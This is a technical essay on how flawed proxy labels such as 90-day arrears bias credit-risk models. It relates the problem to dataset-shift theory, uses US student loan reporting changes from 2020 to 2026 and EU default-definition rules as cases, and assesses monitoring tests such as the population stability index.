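In a 2006 paper, Hand discusses samples from the wrong distribution separately from what he calls "problem uncertainty". Samples can come from the wrong distribution when populations change over time or when lenders see outcomes only for accepted applicants. Problem uncertainty includes errors in class labels, arbitrary class definitions and performance measures that don't match the model's purpose.

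Hand's analysis of label errors doesn't require any change in the population. Suppose that a lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above 10%, and that its labels are wrong for 5% of defaulters and 5% of good payers. An applicant with a true risk of p will then have an apparent risk of 0.05 + 0.9p. The lender will refuse anyone whose true risk is above about 5.6%, although it meant to accept people up to 10%. The same errors wouldn't change any decisions with a cut-off of 50%, where the true and apparent risks are equal. Hand points out that model builders can allow for label errors they expect, and that difficulties arise when they don't expect any.

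His discussion of arbitrary definitions is closer to dataset shift, because he worries mainly that a lender will change its definition of default between building a model and using it. But a definition that never changes can also be wrong for the lender's purpose.

Hand advises against over-refining a model, and he applies this advice to both problems. The advice helps less with a biased label, because even the simplest model, which predicts one default rate per band, reproduces the label's error in full. Hand acknowledges that simple models won't necessarily do better when class definitions change.

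### Whether the gap is a kind of concept shift

One objection is that this gap already has a standard name, concept shift. If P(X,Y) is the training distribution and P(X,Y*) is the distribution that matters in use, the applicants are the same but the relation between features and outcome differs, which fits the definition that Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) defines corrupted labels in almost the same way, with P(X) unchanged and a different probability of the label given X.

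The description is mathematically sound, but it treats two variables as one variable measured at two times. Nothing about the borrowers or the lender has changed, so retraining on new loans won't correct the model. The old model predicts 20.5% for band B, and the rate among new loans with the same flawed label is also about 20.5%. Retraining would work if the label were accurate and a recession had made band B riskier, because the change would appear in the new loans.

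Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of everyone starting to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats" while the pictures stay the same. Unlabeled pictures would not reveal the change, but a few newly labeled ones would. For extreme cases of concept shift, the textbook recommends collecting new labels and training again from scratch. This will not correct a lender's flawed label, because the new labels will have the same flaw.

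Calling the gap "concept shift" is more useful if the lender can observe Y* for some borrowers. The lender then has data from both distributions and can use methods for transferring a model from one to the other.

The term also has several meanings. In *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (2023), Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson distinguish concept drift from concept shift, while other writers use one or other term for a change in what the labels mean:

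| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Concept shift | p(y\|x) changes and p(x) stays the same, or p(x\|y) changes and p(y) stays the same |
| Iacovissi and colleagues | Concept shift | p(y\|x) changes over time |
| Iacovissi and colleagues | Concept drift | p(x,y) changes over time, in any way |
| Hand, reporting a common use | Concept drift | The definitions of the classes change |
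| Dive into Deep Learning | Concept shift | The definitions of the labels change |

The textbook's examples of changing definitions include job titles, the criteria for diagnosing mental illness and the names that Americans in different regions give to soft drinks. A lender would cause this kind of change by cutting its default threshold from 90 days to 60. A recession, by contrast, changes the borrowers' behavior and leaves the definition alone:

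| Event | Does P(Y*\|X) change? | Does P(Y\|X) change? | Does the definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recession makes more freelancers fail | Yes | Yes | No |
| The lender cuts the threshold to 60 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| The lender keeps using the same flawed label | No | No | No |

A validation report's finding of "no concept drift" could therefore be correct under all of these definitions even if the model's predictions of the target were badly wrong.

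### Whether domain shift covers measurement

Another objection is that Storkey's chapter on dataset shift already covers measurement. In the category he calls *domain shift*, the outcome depends on an underlying feature x₀, but the model receives only x = f(x₀), and the map f changes between training and use.

The earlier example of wages and prices rising together fits this category if x₀ is a borrower's income in constant prices and x is the amount on the application form. If wages and prices have both risen by 20% since training, the lender can correct the shift by dividing the incomes on new applications by 1.2.

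This is a measurement problem in the features, and it arises only when the map f changes. If f stays the same, a distorted feature does much less harm than a distorted label. Suppose the lender's staff always record 10% of band B applicants as band A by mistake, and the default label is perfect. Among 100,000 applicants, recorded band A then contains 73,000 people, of whom 3,950 fail to repay. The model predicts a failure rate of 5.4% for recorded band A. Future applicants recorded as band A also fail at that rate, because the staff keep making the same mistake. The lender loses some ability to separate risky borrowers from safe ones, but its predicted probabilities are right.

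A constant error in a feature is the same in training and in use, because the lender uses the recorded feature again whenever it scores an applicant. This doesn't protect the lender from a constant error in the label. The lender doesn't use the recorded label when it scores anyone, and its gain or loss depends on whether the borrower actually repays.

One could extend Storkey's scheme to outcomes by writing Y = g(Y*) and letting g change. This would cover a new arrears threshold but not a flawed label that stays the same, since domain shift requires a change.

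Corfield's chapter, in the same book as Storkey's, takes a broader view of data as "the result of the framing and recording of some interaction with the world". He shows that the choice of features can determine whether there is any shift. In one of his examples, the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of handwritten digits and in 20% of the test images, but has nothing to do with which digit is shown. If the builder drops that pixel, the shift disappears. Changing the features doesn't remove errors in the label, because the lender still trains the model to predict Y.

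### Theories that cover both problems

Theories of *corrupted learning* pose a more serious challenge. They represent shifting populations and inaccurate labels with the same mathematics. They start with a clean distribution P and a *Markov kernel* T, which specifies the probability of each recorded value given the true value. The training data come from the corrupted distribution T(P), and the aim is to predict well under P. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives the example of using diagnoses made by an expert's apprentice to learn to diagnose patients as well as the expert does.

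Iacovissi and colleagues classify kernels by what they change and what the change depends on, and prove that the full classification can represent any change from one joint distribution to another. In its simplest form, covariate shift changes the features based only on the features themselves. The error process P(Y|Y*,X) changes the label based on both the true label and the features.

Rearrest, a common proxy for whether someone commits another crime, illustrates the error process. In a hypothetical population, half the people are Black and half are white, and 50% of each group reoffend. The police fail to rearrest 10% of the Black reoffenders and 20% of the white ones, and arrest nobody by mistake. The recorded reoffending rates are then 45% for Black people and 40% for white people, although the true rates are equal.

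These theories cover both problems in one framework, but their corrections generally require the user to know the kernel. Van Rooyen and Williamson describe the noise process as "in general unknown", but their method is for a process that is fixed, known and reconstructible (a mathematical operation can undo its effect on the distribution). Iacovissi and colleagues also assume a known kernel in their analysis, although they note that several kernels can turn the same clean distribution into the same corrupted one.

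If the lender knew that its label catches 80% of band B's failures and wrongly marks 10% of good payers, it could work out from its records that the true failure rate is 15%. It could do this unless the label marked failures and good payers at the same rate, and so contained no information about who fails. More data would also help again. Van Rooyen and Williamson's 2015 paper shows that known, reversible label noise doesn't change how quickly the error can fall as the sample grows, although each label provides less information. Their lower bound on the error is the same for 10,000 labels with band B's error rates as for 7,000 correct ones.

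The dispute is partly about what a framework should provide. Mazuelas and Pérez (2019), in *General Supervision via Probabilistic Transformations*, also treat noisy labels and covariate shift together. They say the user needs some knowledge of how the training and test variables are related, but that this knowledge is usually "quite modest". Knowing that the label is a noisy version of the target may be modest knowledge. But to price a loan, the lender also has to know whether the label wrongly marks 10% or 15% of band B's good payers, and no general framework can supply that figure.

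*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, by Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, reports an important exception, in which a model can do well on AUROC and balanced error (the average of the error rates in the two classes) even if the corruption rates are unknown. If the label's error rates are the same for everyone, and it records a default more often for borrowers who fail to repay than for good payers, riskier borrowers always have higher recorded default rates. Recorded default rates therefore rank borrowers in the same order as their true risk, so a lender that only ranks applicants may not need to know the error process.

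The invented lender can't rely on this, because its error rates differ between the bands. If the "equal risk" column were true, a model trained on the records would wrongly rank every band B applicant as riskier than every band A applicant. Van Rooyen and Williamson's 2018 paper likewise leaves out label errors that depend on the features. A lender could apply the paper's method separately in each band, but would need to know each band's error rates.

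Menon and colleagues also estimate the corruption rates from a model's predicted probabilities. Guerdan and colleagues list "weak separability" as an assumption of this kind of method. It roughly means that the features identify some people who almost certainly belong to each class. If some applicants were certain to repay, for example, their recorded default rate would equal the label's false positive rate. Credit data rarely allow such certainty. With only two bands, the method would take 3.95% as the false positive rate and 20.5% as the true positive rate, which would imply that everyone in band A repays and nobody in band B does.

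### When the recorded label is the target

The last objection is that some lenders do want to predict arrears. A bank may use a model only to calculate how much capital it must hold, and the rules for that calculation count a debt as in default after 90 days of arrears. If the label follows the legal definition, including its other tests, and the bank applies it correctly, Y and Y* are the same, so there is no measurement-induced bias, however many borrowers later catch up.

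This objection is right and limits the central argument, because a label is biased only in relation to what somebody wants to know. Problems arise when a bank uses the same label for another purpose. Suppose the bank also uses it to set prices, and loses €2,500 on each borrower who fails to repay. The expected loss on a band B loan is €375, but a price based on the recorded default rate would allow for €512.50. In band A, the expected loss is €125, but the price would allow for only €98.75.

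A lender could also avoid any criticism of its label by declaring that arrears had always been its target. Guerdan and colleagues describe a way to check such a claim, the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment in which one imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. There might be none if the lender used the model for the capital calculation, but there would be many if it used the model to decide whom to accept. If the invented lender used a perfect model to refuse everyone in band B who would receive a default label, it would turn away 6,150 people, of whom 2,550 would have repaid. It would also lend to 900 people who would fail to repay. A lender that objects to these results wants to predict something other than arrears.

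### What the target variable bias framework separates

Guerdan and colleagues use *target variable bias* as a general term for systematic differences between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the label in their data. One of their examples is loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness. They draw diagrams of how the data arose, with arrows from causes to effects, and distinguish five sources of bias. The lending examples in this table are extensions of theirs:

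| Source | What happens | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | A borrower falls 90 days behind, gets a default label and then repays in full |
| Intervention effects | A past decision changed the outcome | An early phone call prevents a default |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | A refused applicant has no repayment record |
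| Selection bias | Known or unknown facts about people influenced past decisions, so some groups are over- or under-represented | The lender accepted few people with irregular incomes |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A loan officer noticed that an applicant's business was about to lose its main client |

Their "selection bias" covers more than leaving out cases according to outcome. It also includes selection by a lender that uses only recorded features, which causes covariate shift. The loan officer's private knowledge, which made reject inference so difficult, is confounding in their terms. Intervention effects overlap with what Tal calls target specification bias.

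The framework supports the central argument because it separates measurement error from the other four sources, which arise only when the decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone sees it. Measurement error can arise without either condition. If a lender accepted everyone and treated them all the same way, as the invented lender does, the other four would disappear and measurement error would remain.

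The general term "target variable bias" can hide this distinction. If a reviewer reports only that a model has this bias, the lender can't tell whether to accept a wider range of applicants, record how it treats them, or change its label. The reviewer should name the source, or sources if there are several.

Guerdan and colleagues also suggest ways to examine a measurement model when nobody can observe the target. One is to train a model on one proxy and test it on other outcomes that experts consider relevant. The invented lender could train a model on arrears and test it on write-offs and bankruptcies. Good results on all three would be some evidence for the arrears label, but the evidence would be weak if the outcomes shared a source of error. For example, if the lender writes off loans based on the same arrears count, a disputed bill could make a good payer look like a bad one in both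 records.

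## What each kind of shift looks like through a proxy label

So far, the invented lender's label has been wrong in the same way every year, and its applicants have stayed the same. Real lenders often face a flawed label and a changing population at once. When the recorded default rate changes, they must work out whether the borrowers changed, the label changed, or both.

### How a change in risk reaches the records

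As before, the recorded default rate in a band combines the failures that the label catches with the good payers that it wrongly marks. Rearranging that sum shows how the recorded rate responds to the true one:

recorded rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Band A: recorded rate = 1% + 0.59 × true rate

Band B: recorded rate = 10% + 0.70 × true rate

If the true failure rate rises by one percentage point, the recorded rate rises by only 0.59 points in band A and 0.70 points in band B. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* derives the same relation for error rates that vary freely with the features, provided the true positive rate is above the false positive rate for every kind of applicant.

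In the earlier example of concept shift, band B's true failure rate rose from 15% to 25%, and its recorded rate would have risen from 20.5% to 27.5%. Both the target and the label show concept shift, but the true risk grew by two-thirds and the recorded risk by only a third.

If the error rates change as well, the change in the recorded rate has three parts:

(old TPR − old FPR) × change in true rate

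\+ change in TPR × new true rate

\+ change in FPR × (1 − new true rate)

Only the first part comes from a change in risk. The third can be large because most borrowers are good payers. If a new billing system wrongly marks another 1% of band A's good payers as defaults, the band's recorded rate rises from 3.95% to 4.90%. A lender still using the old error rates would conclude that the true failure rate had risen from 5% to 6.6%. The share of real failures recorded as defaults would have to rise by 19 percentage points to increase the recorded rate by the same amount.

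### When the mix of applicants changes

Covariate shift in the target is also covariate shift in the label if the error process is stable and depends only on the recorded features. In that case neither P(Y*|x) nor P(Y|Y*,x) changes, so P(Y|x) doesn't either. That is why importance weights gave the right recorded rate, 12.2%, when band B grew to half of applicants.

The lender would still overestimate how much its business had deteriorated, because the recorded rate rises by 37% (from 8.9%) while the true rate rises by 25% (from 8% to 10%).

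The condition about recorded features is easy to break. Suppose half of band B's past applicants were seasonal workers and half were freelancers, and the lender doesn't record which. Both groups have a true failure rate of 15%, and the label correctly marks 80% of failures in both. But it also marks as failures 18% of the seasonal workers who repay and only 2% of the freelancers who do, which averages 10%.

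Now the lender advertises in holiday resorts. Band B grows to half of applicants, and 80% of the band are seasonal workers. The false positive rate in band B becomes 0.80 × 18% + 0.20 × 2% = 14.8%, and its recorded default rate rises to 24.6%. The true default rate across all borrowers is still 10%, but 14.3% get a default label, compared with the 12.2% calculated from the weights.

For the target, this is pure covariate shift, and a model of true risk would need no correction. In the records, p(x) and p(y|x) have both changed, a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered impossible to solve. A lender could easily conclude that the advertising had attracted riskier people and raise prices for a band whose risk hadn't changed.

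### When failures become more common

Prior probability shift in the target usually does not appear as prior probability shift in the proxy label. In the earlier case, the true failure rate doubled to 16%, with 10.3% in band A and 27.9% in band B.

For this to be prior probability shift in the label too, the mix of bands among recorded defaulters would have to stay the same. It changes because recorded defaulters are a mixture of real failures and wrongly marked good payers. Each of these groups keeps its own mix of bands, but real failures now make up more of the total:

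| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures, as a share of recorded defaulters | 63.9% | 79.5% |
| Band A's share of those real failures | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Band A's share of the wrongly marked good payers | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Band A's share of all recorded defaulters | 31.0% | 33.5% |

Equal error rates in the two bands wouldn't prevent this. Recorded defaulters would still be a mixture, and its proportions would still move.

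The usual correction for prior probability shift therefore gives the wrong answer even when the lender uses it to predict its own label. The overall recorded rate rises from 8.9% to 14.3%, so the lender multiplies everyone's odds by 1.71. That predicts recorded rates of 6.6% in band A and 30.6% in band B, but the actual recorded rates are 7.1% and 29.5%.

These errors are small beside the bias in the label itself, which has changed too. The difference between the recorded rate and the true rate in a band is:

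FPR × (1 − true rate) − (1 − TPR) × true rate

As failures become more common, the first term shrinks and the second grows. In band B, the label overstated the risk by 5.5 percentage points before the change and by 1.6 afterwards. In band A, it understated the risk by about one point before the change and by more than three afterwards. A lender that had measured these gaps before the change couldn't keep using them as fixed corrections, even though its label worked the same way throughout.

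### When only the label changes

Suppose the lender starts to offer payment holidays, which stop the count of days in arrears. Half of the band A failures that the label used to catch now escape it, so it catches 30% of the band's failures instead of 60%. For simplicity, assume that the holidays make no difference to who eventually repays, and that the label still wrongly marks 1% of good payers. Band A's recorded default rate becomes:

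0.30 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 2.45%

The recorded rate was previously 3.95%, so recorded risk has fallen by 38%, with no change in who applies or who fails. By the standard definitions this is concept shift in the label, and the records would be the same if band A's borrowers had become safer. Retraining the model on the new loans would therefore make the lender's pricing worse. The old model already allowed too little for losses on a band A loan, €98.75 against an expected €125, and the retrained model would allow only €61.25.

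Improving the label can cause a false alarm in the same way. If a longer outcome window raised the share of failures caught in band A from 60% to 90%, the recorded rate would rise to 5.45%. Band A would look 38% riskier, although the new label was more accurate.

### When two changes cancel out

A change in the label can also hide a real change in risk. To find the true rate behind a given recorded rate, the earlier relation can be turned round:

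true rate = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose that the label now catches 30% of band A's failures, but the recorded rate is still 3.95%. The true failure rate is then:

(0.0395 − 0.01) / (0.30 − 0.01) = 10.2%

The risk in band A has doubled, but the change doesn't appear in the features or the recorded labels. Expected losses have reached about €254 per loan, while the model's estimate is still €98.75.

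Partial cancellation is probably common, though exact cancellation would be a coincidence. A recession makes more borrowers fail and also prompts lenders and governments to offer payment holidays, restructure loans and relax the rules on what counts as default. Hand considers it entirely reasonable for a lender to switch from three months of arrears to four if economic conditions changed. Each of these measures tends to lower the recorded default rate just when the true rate is rising.

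The table brings the cases together. The first figure in each pair is for band A and the second for band B.

| What happens | Band B's share | True failure rates | Recorded default rates | Overall rate, true and recorded | What the change looks like in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 5%, 15% | 3.95%, 20.5% | 8%, 8.9% | |
| Band B grows | 50% | 5%, 15% | 3.95%, 20.5% | 10%, 12.2% | Covariate shift |
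| Band B grows, mainly through seasonal workers | 50% | 5%, 15% | 3.95%, 24.6% | 10%, 14.3% | Covariate shift and a riskier band B |
| Failures double, with p(x\|y*) unchanged | 32.3% | 10.3%, 27.9% | 7.1%, 29.5% | 16%, 14.3% | Roughly prior probability shift, but p(x\|y) changes too |
| A recession hurts band B | 30% | 5%, 25% | 3.95%, 27.5% | 11%, 11.0% | Concept shift, smaller than the real one |
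| The label catches fewer failures in band A | 30% | 5%, 15% | 2.45%, 20.5% | 8%, 7.9% | Concept shift, with a safer band A |
| The same, while risk in band A doubles | 30% | 10.2%, 15% | 3.95%, 20.5% | 11.6%, 8.9% | No shift |

Two of the rows have the same overall recorded rate, 14.3%, but the true rate is 10% in one and 16% in the other.

### How US student loan arrears left the records

American student loans went through most of these changes between 2020 and 2026. At the start of the pandemic, the federal government suspended payments and interest on the student loans it owned. As Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Balance and Repayment Trends Since the Pandemic Disruption* (2025) describes, it also marked past-due and defaulted loans as current, and the delinquency rate fell below 1% by November 2022. (Liberty Street Economics is the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of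 New York, or New York Fed.)

Payments resumed in October 2023, after a 43-month pause. For the next year, which the government called an "on-ramp", borrowers had to pay, but nobody reported missed payments to the credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit records.

The pause and the on-ramp are different problems for a model builder. During the pause, most borrowers had nothing to pay, so the records were accurate in showing that they weren't late, but they are a poor guide to how the same people would manage once they owed a monthly payment. During the on-ramp, people missed payments that the records omitted. For federal loans, the share of new arrears that the label recorded dropped to about zero, which makes the on-ramp the cleaner example of a change in the error process alone.

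Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) estimated the missing delinquencies by combining credit records for private loans with the government's figures for federal loans. The resulting "shadow delinquency rate", the share of student debt more than 30 days late, was near 14% throughout 2019 and reached 15.6% by the end of the on-ramp, when 9.7 million people were late on more than $250 billion. The official rate of under 1% counts only debt at least 90 days late, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in thresholds can't explain such a large gap.

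Even the shadow rate may be too low because of a problem with its labels. During the on-ramp, the Education Department reset loans to current once they were more than 90 days late, which artificially lowered the government's figures in the second quarter of 2024.

### What happened when reporting resumed

Missed student loan payments began to appear in credit records again in the first quarter of 2025. The recorded share of student debt at least 90 days late jumped that quarter from below 1% to nearly 8%, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025). A model builder who had only the credit records would have seen a sudden, severe concept shift. But the share of borrowers with a loan at least 90 days late or in default was 13.7%, slightly below the 14.4% of early 2020.

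The New York Fed also publishes the percentage of each type of debt that becomes at least 90 days late. These figures come from New York Fed and New York Fed press releases, and each covers four quarters:

| Four quarters to the end of | Student loans | Car loans | Credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.70% | 2.96% | 7.18% |
| June 2025 | 12.88% | 2.93% | 6.93% |
| December 2025 | 16.19% | 2.95% | 7.13% |
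| June 2026 | 7.83% | 3.00% | 6.97% |

Car loans and credit cards serve as a rough control. If a general deterioration in household finances had caused the jump in student loan delinquency, delinquency on these debts should have risen too, but it hardly moved. This doesn't rule out trouble specific to student borrowers, but KSL's *US household credit troubles ticked up at end of 2025* reports that the New York Fed also linked the high student loan delinquency rate at the end of 2025 to the "resumption of payment reporting".

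The fall in the last row is probably misleading as well. A backlog of old arrears entered the records in the first quarter of 2025. That quarter counts towards every four-quarter total up to December 2025 and then drops out, so the flow would have fallen sharply in 2026 even if borrowers had kept missing payments at a steady rate. A single change in recording can therefore look like a sharp rise in risk followed by a fall a year later.

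The total amount of late debt has kept growing. The share of student debt at least 90 days late was 9.6% at the end of 2025. It was 10.3% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.6% in the second, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026). Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, puts it at 10.9% for the third quarter, although the flow of newly late debt had fallen from 14.26% a year earlier to 7.72%.

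### Real deterioration behind a stable rate

Liberty Street Economics found that student borrowers with payments due were more likely to be behind in early 2025 than in 2020, although comparing the overall rates of 14.4% and 13.7% suggests that borrowers were doing about as well as before the pandemic. The overall rates include people who had no payment to miss. In early 2025, more than 20 million federal borrowers weren't in repayment, for example because they were still studying, and another five million were on plans with a monthly payment of zero. Among borrowers who did have to pay, 23.7% were behind. The overall rate changed little because fewer borrowers had payments due but a larger share of them were late.

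This is a milder version of the invented lender's hidden doubling of risk. The analysts could separate the two changes because they knew who had a payment due. A lender that stored only "delinquent" or "not delinquent" couldn't have done so.

Some borrowers are missing from both rates because credit bureaus remove a defaulted loan after seven years. Only about 1.7 million of the 5.3 million borrowers in default still had those loans on their credit reports.

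### Delayed defaults and the wrong kind of borrower

The date of the apparent shift in the same credit files also depends on whether the label is 90-day delinquency or default. A federal student loan enters default after 270 days of missed payments, so the first new defaults appeared in the last quarter of 2025, three quarters after the first 90-day delinquencies. Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026) estimates that about 1 million borrowers defaulted in that quarter and another 2.6 million in the next.

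The people who defaulted were on average 38.9 years old, compared with 36.4 for those who defaulted in 2018 and 2019. According to the blog, someone who would have defaulted in 2021 may have defaulted in 2025 instead, four years older. A model builder who overlooks this possible delay might read the higher average age as evidence that p(x|y) had changed and older borrowers had become riskier.

They think the delay isn't the whole explanation, because the age distribution has changed shape as well as moving to the right, with noticeably more defaulters over 50. This is suggestive, but the delay alone could also change the shape. The new defaulters are probably a mixture of people whose default the pause delayed and people who would have defaulted now anyway, and only the first group would be four years older as a result.

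The borrowers' histories give some idea of how large the delayed group is. About a quarter of the new defaulters were already behind or in default in 2019. Nearly half had no student loan or no payment due then, which means many of them can't have been heading for default before the pause.

About 7 million borrowers on the SAVE repayment plan were in forbearance while courts considered the plan, so they didn't have to pay and couldn't become delinquent. When they return to repayment, recorded defaults may rise again, and some of that rise will reflect the end of the forbearance rather than a new problem.

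### When one lender's label is another lender's feature

Lenders use credit scores as features, and those scores depend on how other lenders record late payments. When the government marked delinquent student loans as current in 2020, the affected borrowers' median score rose from 501 to 575 within a year, according to Liberty Street Economics. Applicants would have looked safer to a car lender, as if there had been covariate shift, although some were the same people with the same payment history.

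This fits Storkey's category of domain shift, because the mapping from a borrower's real circumstances to the recorded feature had changed. That change probably also altered p(y|x), since some borrowers who now scored 575 would previously have scored about 500.

In 2025, the relationship between borrowers' behavior and their credit scores returned to its earlier form. Newly delinquent borrowers with scores from 620 to 719 lost an average of 140 points in one quarter, and those above 720 lost 177. Many had missed their payments months earlier, so their scores fell well after their behavior had changed.

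Knowing about the hidden arrears could have helped other lenders. By early 2026, 56% of the new student loan defaulters who had credit cards were behind on at least one, and nearly 40% of those with car loans were behind on them, though these are the borrowers in the worst trouble. All delinquent or defaulted student loan borrowers together hold only 2.7% of car loan debt and 2% of credit card debt, so a lender with a typical mix of customers would have noticed little effect on its total losses. But a lender that specialized in recent graduates might have been badly misled.

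### Changes to the European definition of default

In Europe, regulators can change the error process by rewriting a definition. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), a 2024 amendment to EU law required it to review its 2016 guidelines on default and, in particular, to consider giving banks more flexibility over restructured loans. Lawmakers wanted to encourage banks to help struggling borrowers early, which a bank may hesitate to do if it then has to record a default.

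Under the guidelines, a restructuring counts as a default if it reduces the present value of what the borrower owes by more than 1%. Present value is what the future payments are worth today. If lowering the interest rate cuts a debt's present value from €10,000 to €9,850, the loss is 1.5% and the bank must record a default. If the limit were 2%, the same borrower with the same new terms would count as a good payer.

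After a consultation in July 2025, the EBA kept the 1% limit in its *Final Report on Amending GL DoD*, published in May 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA publishes official translation of amended guidelines* (2026), the official translations followed on July 16, and the amended guidelines apply from October 19.

The EBA changed a rule for factoring, in which a business sells its unpaid invoices to a bank. An exceptional threshold for late individual invoices rises from 30 to 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final guidelines on application of definition of default under CRR* (2026). A bank that buys invoices may therefore record fewer defaults after October 2026, even if its customers pay as they did before. The invented lender makes only personal loans, so this amendment wouldn't affect its label.

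The date of such a change matters as much to a model builder as its content. Suppose the invented lender trains a model on band A loans, half from before its label began to miss more failures and half from after. The recorded default rate in the combined data is 3.2%, the average of 3.95% before the change and 2.45% after. The combined rate matches neither label's rate, and it is further from the true rate of 5% than the old label's rate was.

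A lender that has kept its raw payment data can relabel the older loans. But nobody can use credit reports to identify the student loan payments that borrowers missed during the on-ramp, because those missed payments were never reported.

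## What monitoring tests detect and what they miss

A lender tests whether its model still works by comparing recent data with the data used to build the model, because the lender can't wait for every loan to end. Some of these tests need only new applications, while others need recorded outcomes, which take the hypothetical lender in this example a year to collect.

| Test | New data it needs | What it compares |
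|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Features or scores | p(x), usually one feature at a time |
| Two-sample test, or classifier that tells old cases from new | Features | p(x) |
| Label shift estimate from a confusion matrix | Features | p(y), assuming p(x\|y) hasn't changed |
| Gap between the old model and a retrained one | Features and labels | p(y\|x), through its effect on performance |

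### The population stability index

Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides a feature or the model's score into groups. For each group j, let qⱼ be its share of customers when the lender built the model and pⱼ its share now:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

If band B grows from 30% to 50% of the invented lender's applicants, the index is:

(0.50 − 0.70) × ln(0.50 / 0.70) + (0.50 − 0.30) × ln(0.50 / 0.30) = 0.067 + 0.102 = 0.17

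du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a rule of thumb from Lewis, whose definitions of good and bad accounts appeared earlier. An index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

The growth of band B therefore counts as a small change, although the default rate within each band is the same as before. If defaults doubled and p(x|y) stayed the same, band B would grow only to 32.3% and the index would be 0.002. If a recession raised defaults in band B without changing who applied, the index would be exactly zero.

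The rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of applicants or groups. With ten equal groups and only 100 new applicants, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With 100,000 applicants, an index of 0.001 would be far larger than chance could explain.

Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because they flag tiny changes in large samples. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15% and so rejects stability, though few lenders would care about a change that small. As one alternative, du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap between the two distributions, which is 80% when band B grows to half of applicants. The overlap is easier to explain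 to managers, but it still doesn't measure any effect on defaults.

They also warn that such measures cannot distinguish a change in customers from an unstable measurement. Suppose a scorecard treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, but nobody's risk has changed.

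Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, built two artificial changes to show how badly the index can mislead. Their scorecard has two features, and they refitted it after each change:

| | Original | Change 1 | Change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI over all combinations of the features | | 0.751 | 0.005 |
| Constant | −3.73 | −3.74 | −3.26 |
| Weight for level 1 of the first feature | 2.25 | 2.27 | 0.23 |
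| Weight for level 1 of the second feature | −1.36 | −1.39 | 0.87 |
| Weight for level 2 of the second feature | 1.31 | 1.29 | 0.37 |

In change 1, one safe group grew to six times its size, which hardly affected the model. In change 2, the groups stayed about the same size, but the default rate in one of them rose from 5% to 33%. Forrest and Djurovic chose an unbalanced dataset and a model that fits it poorly, so real cases will usually be less extreme. They suggest weighting each group's movement by how much it would alter the model's coefficients. That should produce fewer false alarms, but an early-warning version that uses only population movements can't detect a change in default rates within groups.

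A high index is best treated as a reason to investigate. *CredWise* (2026) compared LendingClub's loans from 2007–2016 with later ones. The index for the share of their credit limits that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. The index for the interest rate rose from 0.07 to 0.15, and the index for income stayed below 0.01. *CredWise* notes that these figures don't establish that the model got worse. The interest rate is partly the lender's decision, so a change in it may reflect pricing as well as borrowers.

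### Tests that tell old applicants from new ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares several ways to do this when there are many features. The simplest is to run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature and lower the p-value threshold to account for the number of tests. With 15 features and a 5% overall error rate, the method signals a shift if at least one p-value is below 0.05 / 15, or 0.33%.

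Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Incomes and debts might each keep the same distribution while more of the debt moves to people with low incomes. A classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones can detect this. The lender labels old applicants 0 and new ones 1, trains the classifier on half of them, and checks whether its accuracy on the other half is better than guessing. Qian and colleagues used this method, called adversarial validation, on LendingClub loans. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) described the approach as simple but relatively unexplored.

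Given equal numbers of old and new applicants to the invented lender, the best classifier for telling them apart labels everyone in band B "new" and everyone in band A "old". If band B has grown to half of applicants, the classifier is right 60% of the time. If failures have doubled but band B has grown only to 32.3%, it is right 51% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from chance without thousands of cases.

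In experiments on images, Rabanser and colleagues got the best results by testing the outputs of a model trained on the old data instead of the raw features. For a lender, that would mean monitoring the distribution of its scores. To find out whether a shift is harmful, they suggest using a classifier that separates old data from new, obtaining true labels for the cases it most confidently identifies as new, and checking the original model's accuracy on them. This is quick if somebody can label an image by looking at it, but a lender would have to wait for repayment outcomes.

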